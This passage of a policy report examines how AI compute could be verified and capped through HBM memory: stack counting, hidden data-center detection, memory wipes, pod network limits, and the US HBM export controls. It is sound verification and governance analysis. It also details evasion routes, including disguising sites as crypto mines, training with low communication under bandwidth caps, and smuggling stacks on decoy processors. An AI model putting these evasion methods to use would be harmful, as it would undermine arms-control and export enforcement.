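The remedy is for inspectors to see the scrap. Plants would keep every rejected stack and package in a sealed store. Inspectors would read the identifiers of those that still respond, count the rest, and watch a machine crush them all. In the example above, the stacking lines alone would produce 8 million rejects a year, or about 22,000 a day, so the counting would have to be automated. Engineers also need time to study failures and would not want outsiders watching them. It would probably satisfy most of them if they could study rejects in the manufacturer's own laboratory for a fixed period, signing each one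 out and back in by serial number.

Inspectors should also compare yields between factories and over time. If a plant's losses stay at 5% while those at similar plants fall to 2%, inspectors should visit it, although it may just be badly run.

### What a 1% error would hide

How accurate the count has to be depends partly on how many stacks the world makes. Neither the memory makers nor Epoch AI publishes that number, but there are two ways to estimate it.

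One way to estimate the number of stacks is to divide HBM revenue by the price per stack. Micron put the HBM market at $35 billion in 2025. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte and 24 to 36 GB per stack, that comes to 65 to 120 million stacks. The price range is for older memory, and newer HBM probably cost more, which would put the count nearer the lower end.

The second uses bandwidth. Epoch AI's total of 70 million TB/s has been growing 4.1-fold a year, so about 53 million TB/s of it came from roughly the latest year of shipments. At 1 TB/s per stack, that is about 53 million stacks in shipped accelerators. Counting scrap and inventories, and allowing for slower stacks, would raise the number.

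A figure of 65 million stacks a year is consistent with both estimates. The illustrative table below shows what a cheat could build with different shares of that output, assuming each accelerator has eight stacks and the 8-bit speed of an Nvidia B200, about 2.5 times that of an H100.

| Share of a year's stacks missing | Stacks | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 650,000 | 81,000 | 205,000 |
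| 0.5% | 325,000 | 41,000 | 103,000 |
| 0.1% | 65,000 | 8,100 | 21,000 |
| 0.05% | 32,500 | 4,100 | 10,300 |

With Rubins instead of B200s, the same 1% would support about 720,000 H100-equivalents. Because the error accumulates, a country that diverted 1% of world output every year would have more than 400,000 hidden accelerators after five years.

The missing memory sets an upper limit on what the cheat could build, because it would still need processors, packaging, servers and networking equipment. If inspectors also had good processor records, the amount it could actually build would probably be much lower, except where the memory was lost through parts falsely reported as scrapped during packaging.

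### Finding the chips that the count misses

If stacks go missing, the next chance to catch them is at the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a hidden site could be before outsiders could no longer find it. They conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, data centers become increasingly hard to distinguish from other buildings.

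| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-meter container |

The largest of these sites would need only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, and it stands out because its cooling equipment is too big for a building that size. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

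The figure of 10,000 is based on one open study by Joshua Clymer, who tested a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows only that detection is possible at 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Four misses are also very few to base a detection threshold on.

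Electricity records could narrow the search, since data centers draw a steady load day and night. A 2023 estimate found 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to visit. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, but a load that small could also belong to any of millions of ordinary businesses.

Deliberate concealment makes all of this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They give no firm estimate of the odds and say concealment has not been studied enough. A site could, for example, be disguised as a cryptocurrency mine, which has an innocent reason for its power use and cooling. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, some using as much as 500 MW.

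About a million chips might remain untraced, which suggests a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling is too low if known owners cheat, because a government could hide chips that belong to a well-known company and Epoch AI would still count them as traced.

Comparing these limits with the table of missing stacks shows how accurate the count needs to be. A count with a 1% error could miss enough memory in a year for about twenty sites at the 10,000 limit, or two at the 100,000 limit. To keep a year's missing stacks below what one concealed site of 100,000 could use, the error would have to be less than about 0.5%. For an unconcealed site of 10,000, the threshold would be about 0.05%, or one stack in 2,000. Even a 1% error would be a big improvement on a million untraced chips, but satellites and intelligence agencies would still have a lot to find.

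An error of 0.05% is plausible for finished stacks, which have serial numbers and pass between companies that keep separate records. It is much less plausible for stacking lines and packaging plants unless inspectors control the scrap. Spending more on scrap inspection would therefore help more than adding another check on shipments.

The target should be a number of stacks instead of a percentage, because production is growing quickly. The HBM market roughly doubled in value between 2024 and 2025. If output doubles, the same percentage error will hide twice as many accelerators.

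Stacks are also a more stable unit than H100-equivalents for this purpose. Satellites can detect the heat from 10 MW of equipment, which used to mean about 10,000 H100s with 50,000 working stacks. NVIDIA's design for a Rubin data center implies that 10 MW will now run about 4,000 Rubins, with 32,000 stacks and the computing speed of 35,000 H100s. The computing power that fits below that limit has therefore more than tripled, while the number of stacks has fallen by about a third. A target of no more than 30,000 unexplained stacks a year would have been reasonable for either generation.

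No stock balance could detect the loss of enough stacks to build the smallest clusters that some treaty drafters worry about. Scher and colleagues would require registration at 16 H100s, which contain 80 working stacks, or about one in 800,000 of the stacks produced in a year.

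## Checking memory after it is installed

A stock count can show that a company owns ten million gigabytes of HBM, but not whether the company uses it to serve customers or to train a model that a treaty forbids. Checking the memory in use may help distinguish the two, because a model has to be in memory while it runs or trains, and training needs much more memory. Researchers have proposed monitoring chips, tests of what the memory contains, and limits on how much memory each group of machines can share. All of these work only at sites that inspectors already know about.

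### A monitoring chip under each stack

In *Guaranteeable Memory* (2025), Petrie proposed that manufacturers put an open-source "guarantee chiplet" (a small die that shares a package with others) beneath the HBM stacks inside an accelerator. Data moving between the processor and its memory would pass this point, so the chiplet could record it directly. It could also record the processor's instructions, which pass through memory too.

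The chiplet would turn what it records into attestations, signed statements that an inspector can check. Like the secure processor in the FlexHEG designs, it could take snapshots of the memory. It could also report the instructions sent to the processor and check random steps of a declared computation by confirming that the inputs produce the outputs. If one declared step in a thousand were false, checking 5,000 random steps would give a 99% chance of finding at least one.

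Random checks can confirm that the declared work took place, but ruling out undeclared work is harder because the chiplet would also have to flag memory traffic that the declared work doesn't explain. Accelerators spread their data across several stacks, so inspectors would presumably have to combine the records from all the chiplets in a package.

The main advantage is that the evidence wouldn't depend on the processor, whereas reading a stack's serial number does today. The chiplet would also be hard to reach inside the package, and one design could serve several brands of accelerator because they share the HBM standard.

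Both sides would still have to trust the chiplet. Publishing the design lets anyone look for flaws in it, but doesn't prove that the factory built the same thing. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of checks, with the most demanding reserved for the most critical chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) avoids shared chips because an attacker could compromise part of the design, the silicon or the packaging, and no software update could repair the damage. It instead proposes recording a data center's network traffic with equipment that each side can check using its own hardware.

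The supply chain would need monitoring too, a condition that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set for FlexHEG's enclosures and processors in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. A device that can copy memory can also copy a company's model weights. To protect secrecy, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose encrypting the data and releasing only limited claims, for example that a model took less than an agreed number of FLOP to train.

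SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would have to accept the chiplet under their memory stacks, and TSMC would have to package it. If the chiplet required one more bonding step with a 99% success rate, manufacturers would lose about 1% of stacks, or 650,000 a year at the output estimated earlier. Nobody appears to have published a prototype. The chiplet can't be added to accelerators already sold, because the memory in a finished package can't be replaced.

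A monitor may be easier to add to HBM4. Traffic between the stack and the processor already passes through the base die, so a monitor built into that die would not need a separate chiplet. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that HBM currently has little or no programmable computing of its own, although designers have proposed versions that do some calculations in or near the memory. It describes any processors added to HBM as a promising place for FlexHEG checks.

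TSMC already makes base dies for SK Hynix's HBM4, so the skills to put more logic in them exist. But a chip designer orders a custom base die for its own accelerator, so a monitor inside it would lose much of its independence from the company under inspection. Inspectors would also have to examine every custom version instead of one open design.

### Filling memory to show that nothing else is there

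Inspectors could test existing machines without adding a chip to the package. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes "memory challenges", which are timed requests for data that a machine should be holding. Inspectors can use them to confirm that a declared model is present and, if the requested data fills the machine's whole memory, that there is no room for anything undeclared. Researchers call this proof of memory.

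A memory wipe uses the same idea to erase whatever was there before:

1. The owner stops normal work and starts a minimal operating system.
2. The machine fills its memory with random-looking data that the inspector can reproduce.
3. The inspector requests the contents of randomly chosen locations and rejects wrong or late replies.
4. The owner reloads the approved model and resumes work.

Suppose a server has eight H100s with 640 GB of HBM in total, and the owner keeps 6.4 GB of it for a hidden program. The correct data will be missing from 1% of locations. After 500 random requests, the inspector has more than a 99% chance of hitting at least one of those locations. If the owner keeps only 1 GB, the chance falls to 54%, and the inspector needs about 3,000 requests to reach 99%.

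The time limit matters because a cheater could store the data elsewhere or calculate it on request. According to Cankaya, reading a machine's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another machine over a fast network adds one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably measure this difference between servers. Inspectors may therefore have to disconnect the machines from one another or put a probe in every server, which would be expensive.

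Recalculation is a separate problem, and Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to prevent it. Sending enough random data to fill a whole rack, about 500 TB including its disks, would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo Design instead has the machine generate the data from a short seed supplied by the inspector. Each value is a hash, a scrambled number calculated from earlier values:

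L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

Here L(n) is the value for location n, H is the hash function, and p₁ to pₖ are the locations that n depends on. Anyone who discards a value must redo a long chain of calculations to recover it. The inspector can calculate some of the values in advance without storing the full set.

Amodo Design allows 1 millisecond for each reply. The processor in its test could calculate 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in a millisecond. The method uses only values that take at least 65,536 hashes to recover, so a cheat with the same processor would need at least 1.6 milliseconds. A cheat with a faster processor might beat the limit, so the inspector needs to know what hardware is available.

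Amodo Design first ran the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, and erased more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory and all of an attached solid-state disk. It then tested the hashing on a server with Nvidia H200s. The simplest version would have taken 61 hours to fill 130 gibibytes (about 140 GB), because most of the calculated values were too easy to recover and had to be thrown away. Dividing the memory into sections made this much faster. Scaling up the results, Amodo Design estimates that wiping the HBM and ordinary memory of one GB200 tray would take about 43 minutes.

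Disks take far longer to fill. A 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB/s slowed sharply after the first 12 gibibytes and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that pace, a GB200 system with 15 TB of disk storage would need more than 24 hours. Writing to several disks at once or moving storage out of the trays might help, but Amodo Design has not yet tested either.

A daily 43-minute wipe would take a machine out of service about 3% of the time, not counting the time to reload the model. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. Downtime isn't quite the same as purchase cost, but to keep it below 1%, an owner could wipe each machine only about once every three days, and could hardly ever wipe machines that keep their disks.

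The estimates may also change. Amodo Design corrected its first results, which left out part of the security requirement, and it has not yet published how long the requests and replies would take. It expects to leave less than 1 gibibyte unwiped, but hasn't finished reducing the GPU drivers that must remain in memory. The tests didn't cover the memory in network switches. Nobody has published a test that wipes a complete AI rack while its owner tries to cheat.

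A wipe also checks the memory at only one moment. During normal operation, the memory holds data about users' conversations, which changes constantly and which the inspector can't predict. The rack in one design described below has 13.5 TB of HBM, and the model it runs takes up 6 TB. Most of the remaining space could hold legitimate conversation data or an undeclared model. Cankaya lists finding a practical way to check such varied data during normal operation as an open problem.

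Some researchers have tried to solve this with cryptography. *notes on software based compute usage verification* sketches a way to prove that a machine is doing little besides an approved calculation. The note describes even its simpler protocol, which is meant to prove that a machine is doing nothing, as very brittle, and nobody had checked it against an H100's real specifications. The version for useful work relies on cryptographic tools that would slow the machine enormously. As a plainer alternative, the note suggests putting the GPUs in a data center in Greenland and having an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together.

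*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) estimates how busy a GPU is by giving it timed tasks. The method is designed for cases where neither the GPU nor its server can be trusted. It doesn't show what the GPU is computing.

### Limits for each group of machines

Training and running a model differ much more in network traffic than in HBM use. Copies of a finished model can serve different customers independently, but copies in training must repeatedly exchange gradients. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) illustrates this with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up about 1.34 TB, so a copy that sends and receives them every ten seconds needs about 270 GB/s of bandwidth. Running the model on 72 GPUs would require only about 1.4 MB/s for text going in and out, nearly 200,000 times less.

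A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would let inspectors restrict the links between chips for this reason. It would also let them restrict memory bandwidth, but that seems a poor way to separate the two activities, because it would hurt the permitted work first.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested network limits under the supervision of MIRI's Aaron Scher. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, and measured the traffic between them, leaving out the initial loading of each model.

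| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training | Occasional bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 KB/s on average |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating video | Short bursts below 1 MB/s |

The low-communication run used DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone for many steps before exchanging updates. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the bursts of traffic still triggered the alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a limit of 1 MB/s for their small setup.

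Their traffic figures also suggest how much such a limit would slow training. The ordinary run's 10 TB would take about an hour and a half to send at 2 GB/s and nearly four months at 1 MB/s. The DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take about 28 hours at 1 MB/s. That is roughly 20 times as long as the ordinary run's traffic would take at 2 GB/s, but well short of the 100-fold slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin give as an example of a prohibitive one. These figures come from a model with only 8 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to frontier training, but they show why a limit that stops ordinary training may be much less effective against methods designed to communicate less.

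Network limits can work on chips already sold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, with no new hardware. But these would run on the owner's machines, so a dishonest owner could easily falsify the readings. A treaty would need physically separate equipment and a check that no other connections exist. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Amodo Design has prototyped limits using separate network processors.

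### What a memory limit adds

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes limiting memory as well as network traffic. Operators would divide a data center into "pods", each just large enough to run an approved model. The example pod, a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs with 13.5 TB of HBM, is meant for a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable, which Lucid Computing estimates at 6 trillion parameters.

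A device at the edge of each pod would limit the pod's traffic to 125 MB/s in each direction. Lucid Computing chose this figure to leave room for image-heavy requests, which could need 30 to 60 MB/s. A router would send every request to a randomly chosen pod, making it hard for pods to work together on training.

The memory limit matters most when someone tries to train a much larger model. Lucid Computing considers one with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the approved model. At 8 bytes per parameter, training would require 480 TB of memory. The owner would have to split the model across 36 pods, or 16 if the owner also used the slower memory attached to the rack's general-purpose processors. The pods would have to pass intermediate results to one another through their restricted links.

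Lucid Computing calculates the slowdown for the 16-pod case roughly as follows. Without restrictions, each pod could process 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. With them:

- Each token makes 30 trips between pods, 15 forward and 15 back.
- Each trip carries about 8 KB, assuming the owner can compress the data to a quarter of its usual size.
- Random routing means that each message takes about 16 attempts to reach the right pod.

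That comes to almost 4 MB per token, so a 125 MB/s link can handle about 32 tokens a second. Training would be about 370 times slower. Lucid Computing gives a 350-fold slowdown as its cautious minimum and 1,000 to 10,000-fold as its central range. These figures come from an analysis by an AI research tool, not from an experiment.

The minimum may be too high. The calculation assumes each GPU performs about 10,000 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, twice the rating used earlier for Nvidia's B200. At the lower rating, unrestricted training would be half as fast and the penalty would be about 190. But the slower pod would also serve fewer customers, so inspectors could tighten its network limit to make up the difference.

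Newer racks pose a bigger problem because they hold more memory, up to about 75 TB of both kinds combined in a Rubin rack. Counting only HBM would miss most of this increase. By the same calculation, the 60-trillion-parameter model would fit in 7 racks instead of 16, and the slowdown would be only about 106-fold. Inspectors would have to reduce the memory available to each pod, tighten its network limit, or accept weaker protection.

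Random routing may also be less effective if the operator can choose which pods share a router, with the slowdown falling to about 25-fold. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to assign pods at random and reshuffle them regularly. It also wants operators to declare all local storage, because undeclared disks would let each pod hold more of a forbidden model.

The owner wouldn't need new accelerators, but would have to rebuild much of the software around them. Web searches, programs and other tools would have to run outside the pod, and their results would return as new requests. Random routing would also prevent a pod from keeping one user's conversation ready for the next message, so the system would have to send and process the earlier text again. Lucid Computing hasn't measured how much extra data transfer and computation this would require. The design still needs a prototype and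 security tests.

The proposal does not try to stop training of models that fit inside one pod, changes to existing models, or reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. A pod with 13.5 TB of HBM could hold about 840 billion parameters during training at 16 bytes each. At 40% of its lower speed rating, it could complete a 10^24 FLOP run, the size that the MIRI draft would ban, in about 80 days. A pod sized for today's largest models is therefore far too large for enforcing that ban.

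Reinforcement learning is also a harder case for network limits, because much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a task. An owner could do that work on declared machines and update the weights elsewhere. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this or methods that train only a small set of added weights.

Memory wipes could remove undeclared models from the pods. Sending 671 GB of weights to a machine takes almost eight days at 1 MB/s, so a daily wipe would erase them before they had all arrived. The same transfer takes about an hour and a half at Lucid Computing's 125 MB/s, so the owner could use the model for most of the day. The wipe frequency and the bandwidth limit therefore have to be set together. Inspectors would also need a faster, controlled route for approved models, because reloading 6 TB at 125 MB/s would take 13 hours.

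Power measurements could help detect training inside a pod, where network limits have little effect. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp used the current drawn by a GPU to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy, including on model families that were new to their system. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of GPU with readings from the chips themselves. Inspectors can clamp a current sensor onto an existing GPU's power supply without access to its memory. But they need trustworthy examples of the declared work for comparison, and an owner might try to corrupt those examples by training while the inspectors record.

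## The US export controls on HBM: stockpiling, smuggling and enforcement

Most of the schemes described so far are only proposals. The US rule on HBM exports has been in force since December 2024, long enough for buyers to stockpile and for smugglers to find a way around it. The rule is the best test of a cap so far, though an imperfect one because it doesn't limit world output.

### What the rule covers

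The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a license to send HBM to China, Macau and certain other countries if its "memory bandwidth density" (the stack's bandwidth divided by its area) is above 2 GB/s per square millimeter. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded this limit. A current HBM3E stack has about 10 GB/s per square millimeter, or about five times the limit.

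BIS used density because chip designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks. The definition also covers any DRAM above the threshold, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard, so manufacturers can't avoid the controls by selling the same product under another name.

CSIS gives the threshold as 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter, but in the official text that figure is the ceiling for the license exception described earlier. In practice, much as CSIS describes, Chinese buyers can still get HBM2, which dates from 2016, under tight conditions, but not the newer generations.

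South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM, so a rule for American exporters alone would have achieved little. BIS relied on a "foreign direct product" provision, which extends US export law to goods that foreign companies make abroad using American technology, software or equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix make all their chips with American equipment, according to CSIS. The license requirement also depends on where the buyer is headquartered, so an exporter needs a license to sell HBM to a company headquartered in China even if the delivery goes to a subsidiary in Vietnam. BIS normally refuses licenses for Chinese companies and grants them for companies from unrestricted countries that operate in China.

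The rule stops applying once a manufacturer has packaged the HBM with a processor, provided that processing is the "dominant function" of the combined chip. BIS reasoned that its rules on finished chips would then apply, but those rules are based on a chip's processing performance, not how much memory it carries. HBM attached to a logic die that only acts as its control interface still needs a license. BIS gave no test for which function is dominant when a chip has a working processor that the buyer doesn't want.

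BIS knew that people might divert loose stacks, and it cited that risk when it excluded HBM from two other license exceptions. It seems not to have expected anyone to remove the stacks from a finished package.

### What has changed since

Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its next rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). According to the official summary on FR Tracker, it gave foundries and packaging companies extra procedures for checking orders for advanced chips, and it amended and clarified parts of the December rule. The bureau then corrected the entry in its control list that covers both AI chips and HBM. Later decisions affected HBM mostly indirectly.

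| Date | Decision | Effect on HBM |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Extra checks for foundries and packaging companies | Aimed at advanced processors, so of limited use against deliberately weak ones |
| February 2025 | Correction to the control-list entry | Technical |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the "Affiliates Rule" | Majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted companies could keep buying controlled goods |
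| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing for Nvidia's H200 | HBM can enter China legally inside accelerators |
| December 31, 2026 | Planned expiry of a temporary license | Ends a grace period for supply chains that pass HBM through China |

The packaging exclusion was still in place in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*.

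### The stockpile

The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, but exporters had until December 31 to comply with its HBM controls. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). The report puts Samsung's direct sales to China at 11.4 million stacks in all, and the total from every supplier and route at 13 million.

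AI Frontiers gives the same total but divides it differently, reporting that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the announcement and 7 million afterward. In SemiAnalysis's figures, Samsung directly sold 4.4 million stacks before the announcement, and the other 1.6 million came from elsewhere. The difference matters little for China's supply, but an inspector trying to match the stockpile to Samsung's sales records would need to know which version is right.

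Huawei's Ascend 910C carries eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of them:

13,000,000 stacks ÷ 8 stacks per chip = 1,625,000 chips

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) rates a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs at 300,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 780 TFLOP/s per chip, compared with the 600 that Rahman lists. At 780, the chips that the stockpile could equip would match about 1.28 million H100s. The memory was also cheap, as Epoch AI values the December shipments at about $1.4 billion, or roughly $200 a stack.

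Samsung had failed to win a place in the supply chains of Western accelerator designers, so it had spare HBM and a strong reason to sell it to eager customers in China. According to AI Frontiers, signals from the US government gave those customers nine months of warning before the rule appeared. If the rule had taken effect on the day it was announced, it would have stopped at most 7 million of the 13 million stacks.

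The stockpile delayed the effect of the controls for about a year. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and was on course for 805,000 in 2025, and they expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Even at eight stacks each, those chips would have needed only 10.5 million stacks. The rest of the stockpile presumably went to other Chinese designers, failed in packaging or stayed in a warehouse. AI Frontiers wrote in February 2026 that Huawei was still relying mainly on stockpiled Samsung memory, so the supply may have lasted somewhat longer than SemiAnalysis expected.

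Huawei had also stockpiled processors. It obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through another company, in violation of export controls. With both dies and HBM in storage, it could keep building accelerators after losing access to the factories that made these components.

### Memory attached to processors nobody wanted

Smugglers began using the packaging exclusion almost as soon as the rule took effect. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied older HBM2E stacks to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese chip design company, which had a contractor package them with cheap processors. Faraday then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could recover the memory. CoAsia's revenue had jumped just after the controls came in.

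Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, also told the *Taipei Times* that nobody could recover HBM from such a package.

By September 2025, SemiAnalysis believed this trade had stopped, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal. It credited its own disclosures, made privately in January and publicly later, and warned that memory might still be arriving by other routes. The revenue figures are useful evidence about those companies, but they would not reveal a new company doing the same thing.

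In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that a method of smuggling HBM into China was spreading. Stan (2026) summarizes the account in *HBM smuggling*. A smuggler owns a chip design company, which gives him a reason to order HBM, although its processors are too weak for data centers. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia combine the processors with the HBM, and the packages go to Hong Kong declared as processors. Couriers take them into mainland China, where workshops keep the memory and throw the processors away, though many of the HBM stacks are ruined.

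This time the memory was HBM3E, the generation in most current accelerators, and the buyers were mainly Huawei's customers. Huawei had told some of them that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some to find the memory themselves. Huawei plans to launch the chip early in 2027.

A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that an HBM3E stack had cost several hundred dollars a year earlier and now cost about $4,000. An accelerator needs six to eight stacks, so its memory alone would cost $24,000 to $32,000. For comparison, Huawei's current top model, the Ascend 950DT, sells for about $37,000.

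TechRadar points out that the report depends heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. But the method it describes matches what SemiAnalysis described eighteen months earlier, and people who took apart Ascend 910Cs found memory from both companies, though that memory could have come from the legal stockpile.

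The decoy packages may not be legal even under the current rule. SemiAnalysis called the earlier shipments technically allowed, but TechRadar argues that processing can hardly be the dominant function of a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. TechRadar's argument seems stronger. However, BIS has not commented on the new report, and the dominant-function test won't stop shipments unless someone applies it.

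*The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026) reports that brokers supplying the Chinese market also sell stacks recovered from old Nvidia accelerators and surplus stock from companies that canceled or cut back their projects. It says South Korean customs had found about $560 million of trade violations by May 2026, more than in all of 2025. About a third involved strategic goods, including chips that exporters had shipped without permission or under false declarations.

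That third, about $187 million, is the nearest thing to an official figure, but we can infer very little about HBM from it. It also covers other strategic goods, and the number of stacks it could represent depends on the price. It would equal 47,000 stacks at $4,000 each, enough for about 6,000 accelerators, or 374,000 stacks at $500 each.

### What the price suggests

The price is more informative than the customs figures. At the older price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte, an HBM3E stack of 24 to 36 GB would cost roughly $290 to $540, so the several hundred dollars that Chinese buyers were paying in late 2025 may have included little premium for smuggling. The controls were almost a year old by then, but the stockpile was still supplying Huawei's production.

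By November 2026 the price had risen perhaps tenfold. HBM has become more expensive everywhere, but TrendForce forecasts an average rise of 121% for the whole of 2027, so the worldwide shortage probably explains only part of the jump. If smuggling could meet Chinese companies' demand, competition among smugglers should have kept the price much lower. The price therefore suggests that the controls now hold back a lot of HBM, although it can't show how much still gets through.

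It also attracts more smugglers. According to SBS News, one of them told The Information that the authorities were more likely to notice his route because so many imitators were using it. He expected South Korea and the United States to tighten enforcement and planned to sell most of his stake in the company in 2027.

Supplying a large project this way would be expensive and hard to hide. A project building 100,000 accelerators with eight stacks each would need 800,000 working stacks, worth $3.2 billion at the November price. Those stacks would make up over 1% of the world's estimated output in 2025, not counting the ones smugglers ruin. Someone comparing the memory makers' sales with the accelerators on the market would have a good chance of noticing the gap.

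### The memory that arrives legally

The US government opened a legal route to China for HBM attached to powerful processors at a time when smugglers were hiding stacks behind weak ones. On January 13, 2026, BIS moved license applications to export the H200 and comparable accelerators to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). Each H200 contains 141 GB of HBM.

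Applicants must certify that the sales won't materially delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American customers. Total shipments to China can't exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users. The chips must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff.

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that these terms would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. A million H200s contain 141 million GB of HBM. China's stockpile of 13 million stacks amounted to about 208 million GB, if every stack was the 16 GB size that the Ascend 910C uses. One licensing decision could therefore give China about two-thirds as much HBM as it had accumulated from all sources before the controls, and the HBM would be newer. The H200s' combined speed in 16-bit arithmetic would be about three-quarters that of all the Ascends the stockpile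 could equip.

China may not buy that many chips. Tang and Tran report that the Chinese government was approving imports selectively, in some cases only for companies that also bought Chinese chips, and had warned companies against buying foreign chips unless they had to.

Whether the H200 licenses contradict the HBM rule depends on what the rule is for. BIS said it wanted to slow China's efforts to make its own advanced AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. Selling finished American accelerators doesn't supply Huawei's packaging lines, and AI Frontiers notes that part of the motive for the sales was to take customers away from Huawei. But if the goal is to limit how much AI computing China has, a gigabyte of HBM in an H200 matters as much as a gigabyte in a Huawei Ascend. Tang and Tran complain that the US government has never settled whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its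 progress or only influence how it develops.

The licensed chips are easy to count on the way in because every one passes through an American laboratory, but Tang and Tran think the US government would find it very difficult to check who uses them after that. The trade in HBM stacks from old Nvidia accelerators suggests that people could eventually remove memory from some of the licensed chips too.

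### Whether the controls worked

The best argument for the controls is that memory became the main limit on Huawei's output. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, Huawei's Chinese foundry, would soon be able to make several million Ascend processors a year. It forecast that Huawei could finish only about 300,000 accelerators in 2026 without more foreign HBM, but more than 5 million with enough memory.

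The Chinese government's behavior supports the same conclusion. During trade talks in 2025, it asked the United States to relax the restrictions on HBM. According to SemiAnalysis, it did not ask for better access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

However, the gap between 300,000 and 5 million Ascends greatly overstates what the controls achieved. Five million would need 40 million HBM stacks, about 60% of the world's estimated output in 2025. American designers were already buying nearly everything the memory makers could produce, so Huawei could not have bought that much even without the controls. The forecast also assumed no smuggling. SemiAnalysis argues for stricter controls, so its larger number deserves some caution, though critics of the controls can also cite its account of the stockpile.

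Critics have a good case that the controls were poorly executed. The US government signaled the rule for months before issuing it, allowed another month for shipping, and left an exclusion that smugglers exploited almost immediately. It then licensed the sale of accelerators containing the same kind of memory. BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, as CSIS points out, so it depends heavily on companies to police themselves.

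A broader criticism is that controls push China to build its own industry. Tang and Tran warn that each extra condition may shorten the period in which China depends on American suppliers. But they find that renewed access to the H200 doesn't appear to have changed China's drive for self-sufficiency. If China is going to build its own memory industry anyway, the controls may speed this up somewhat, but relaxing them would not stop it.

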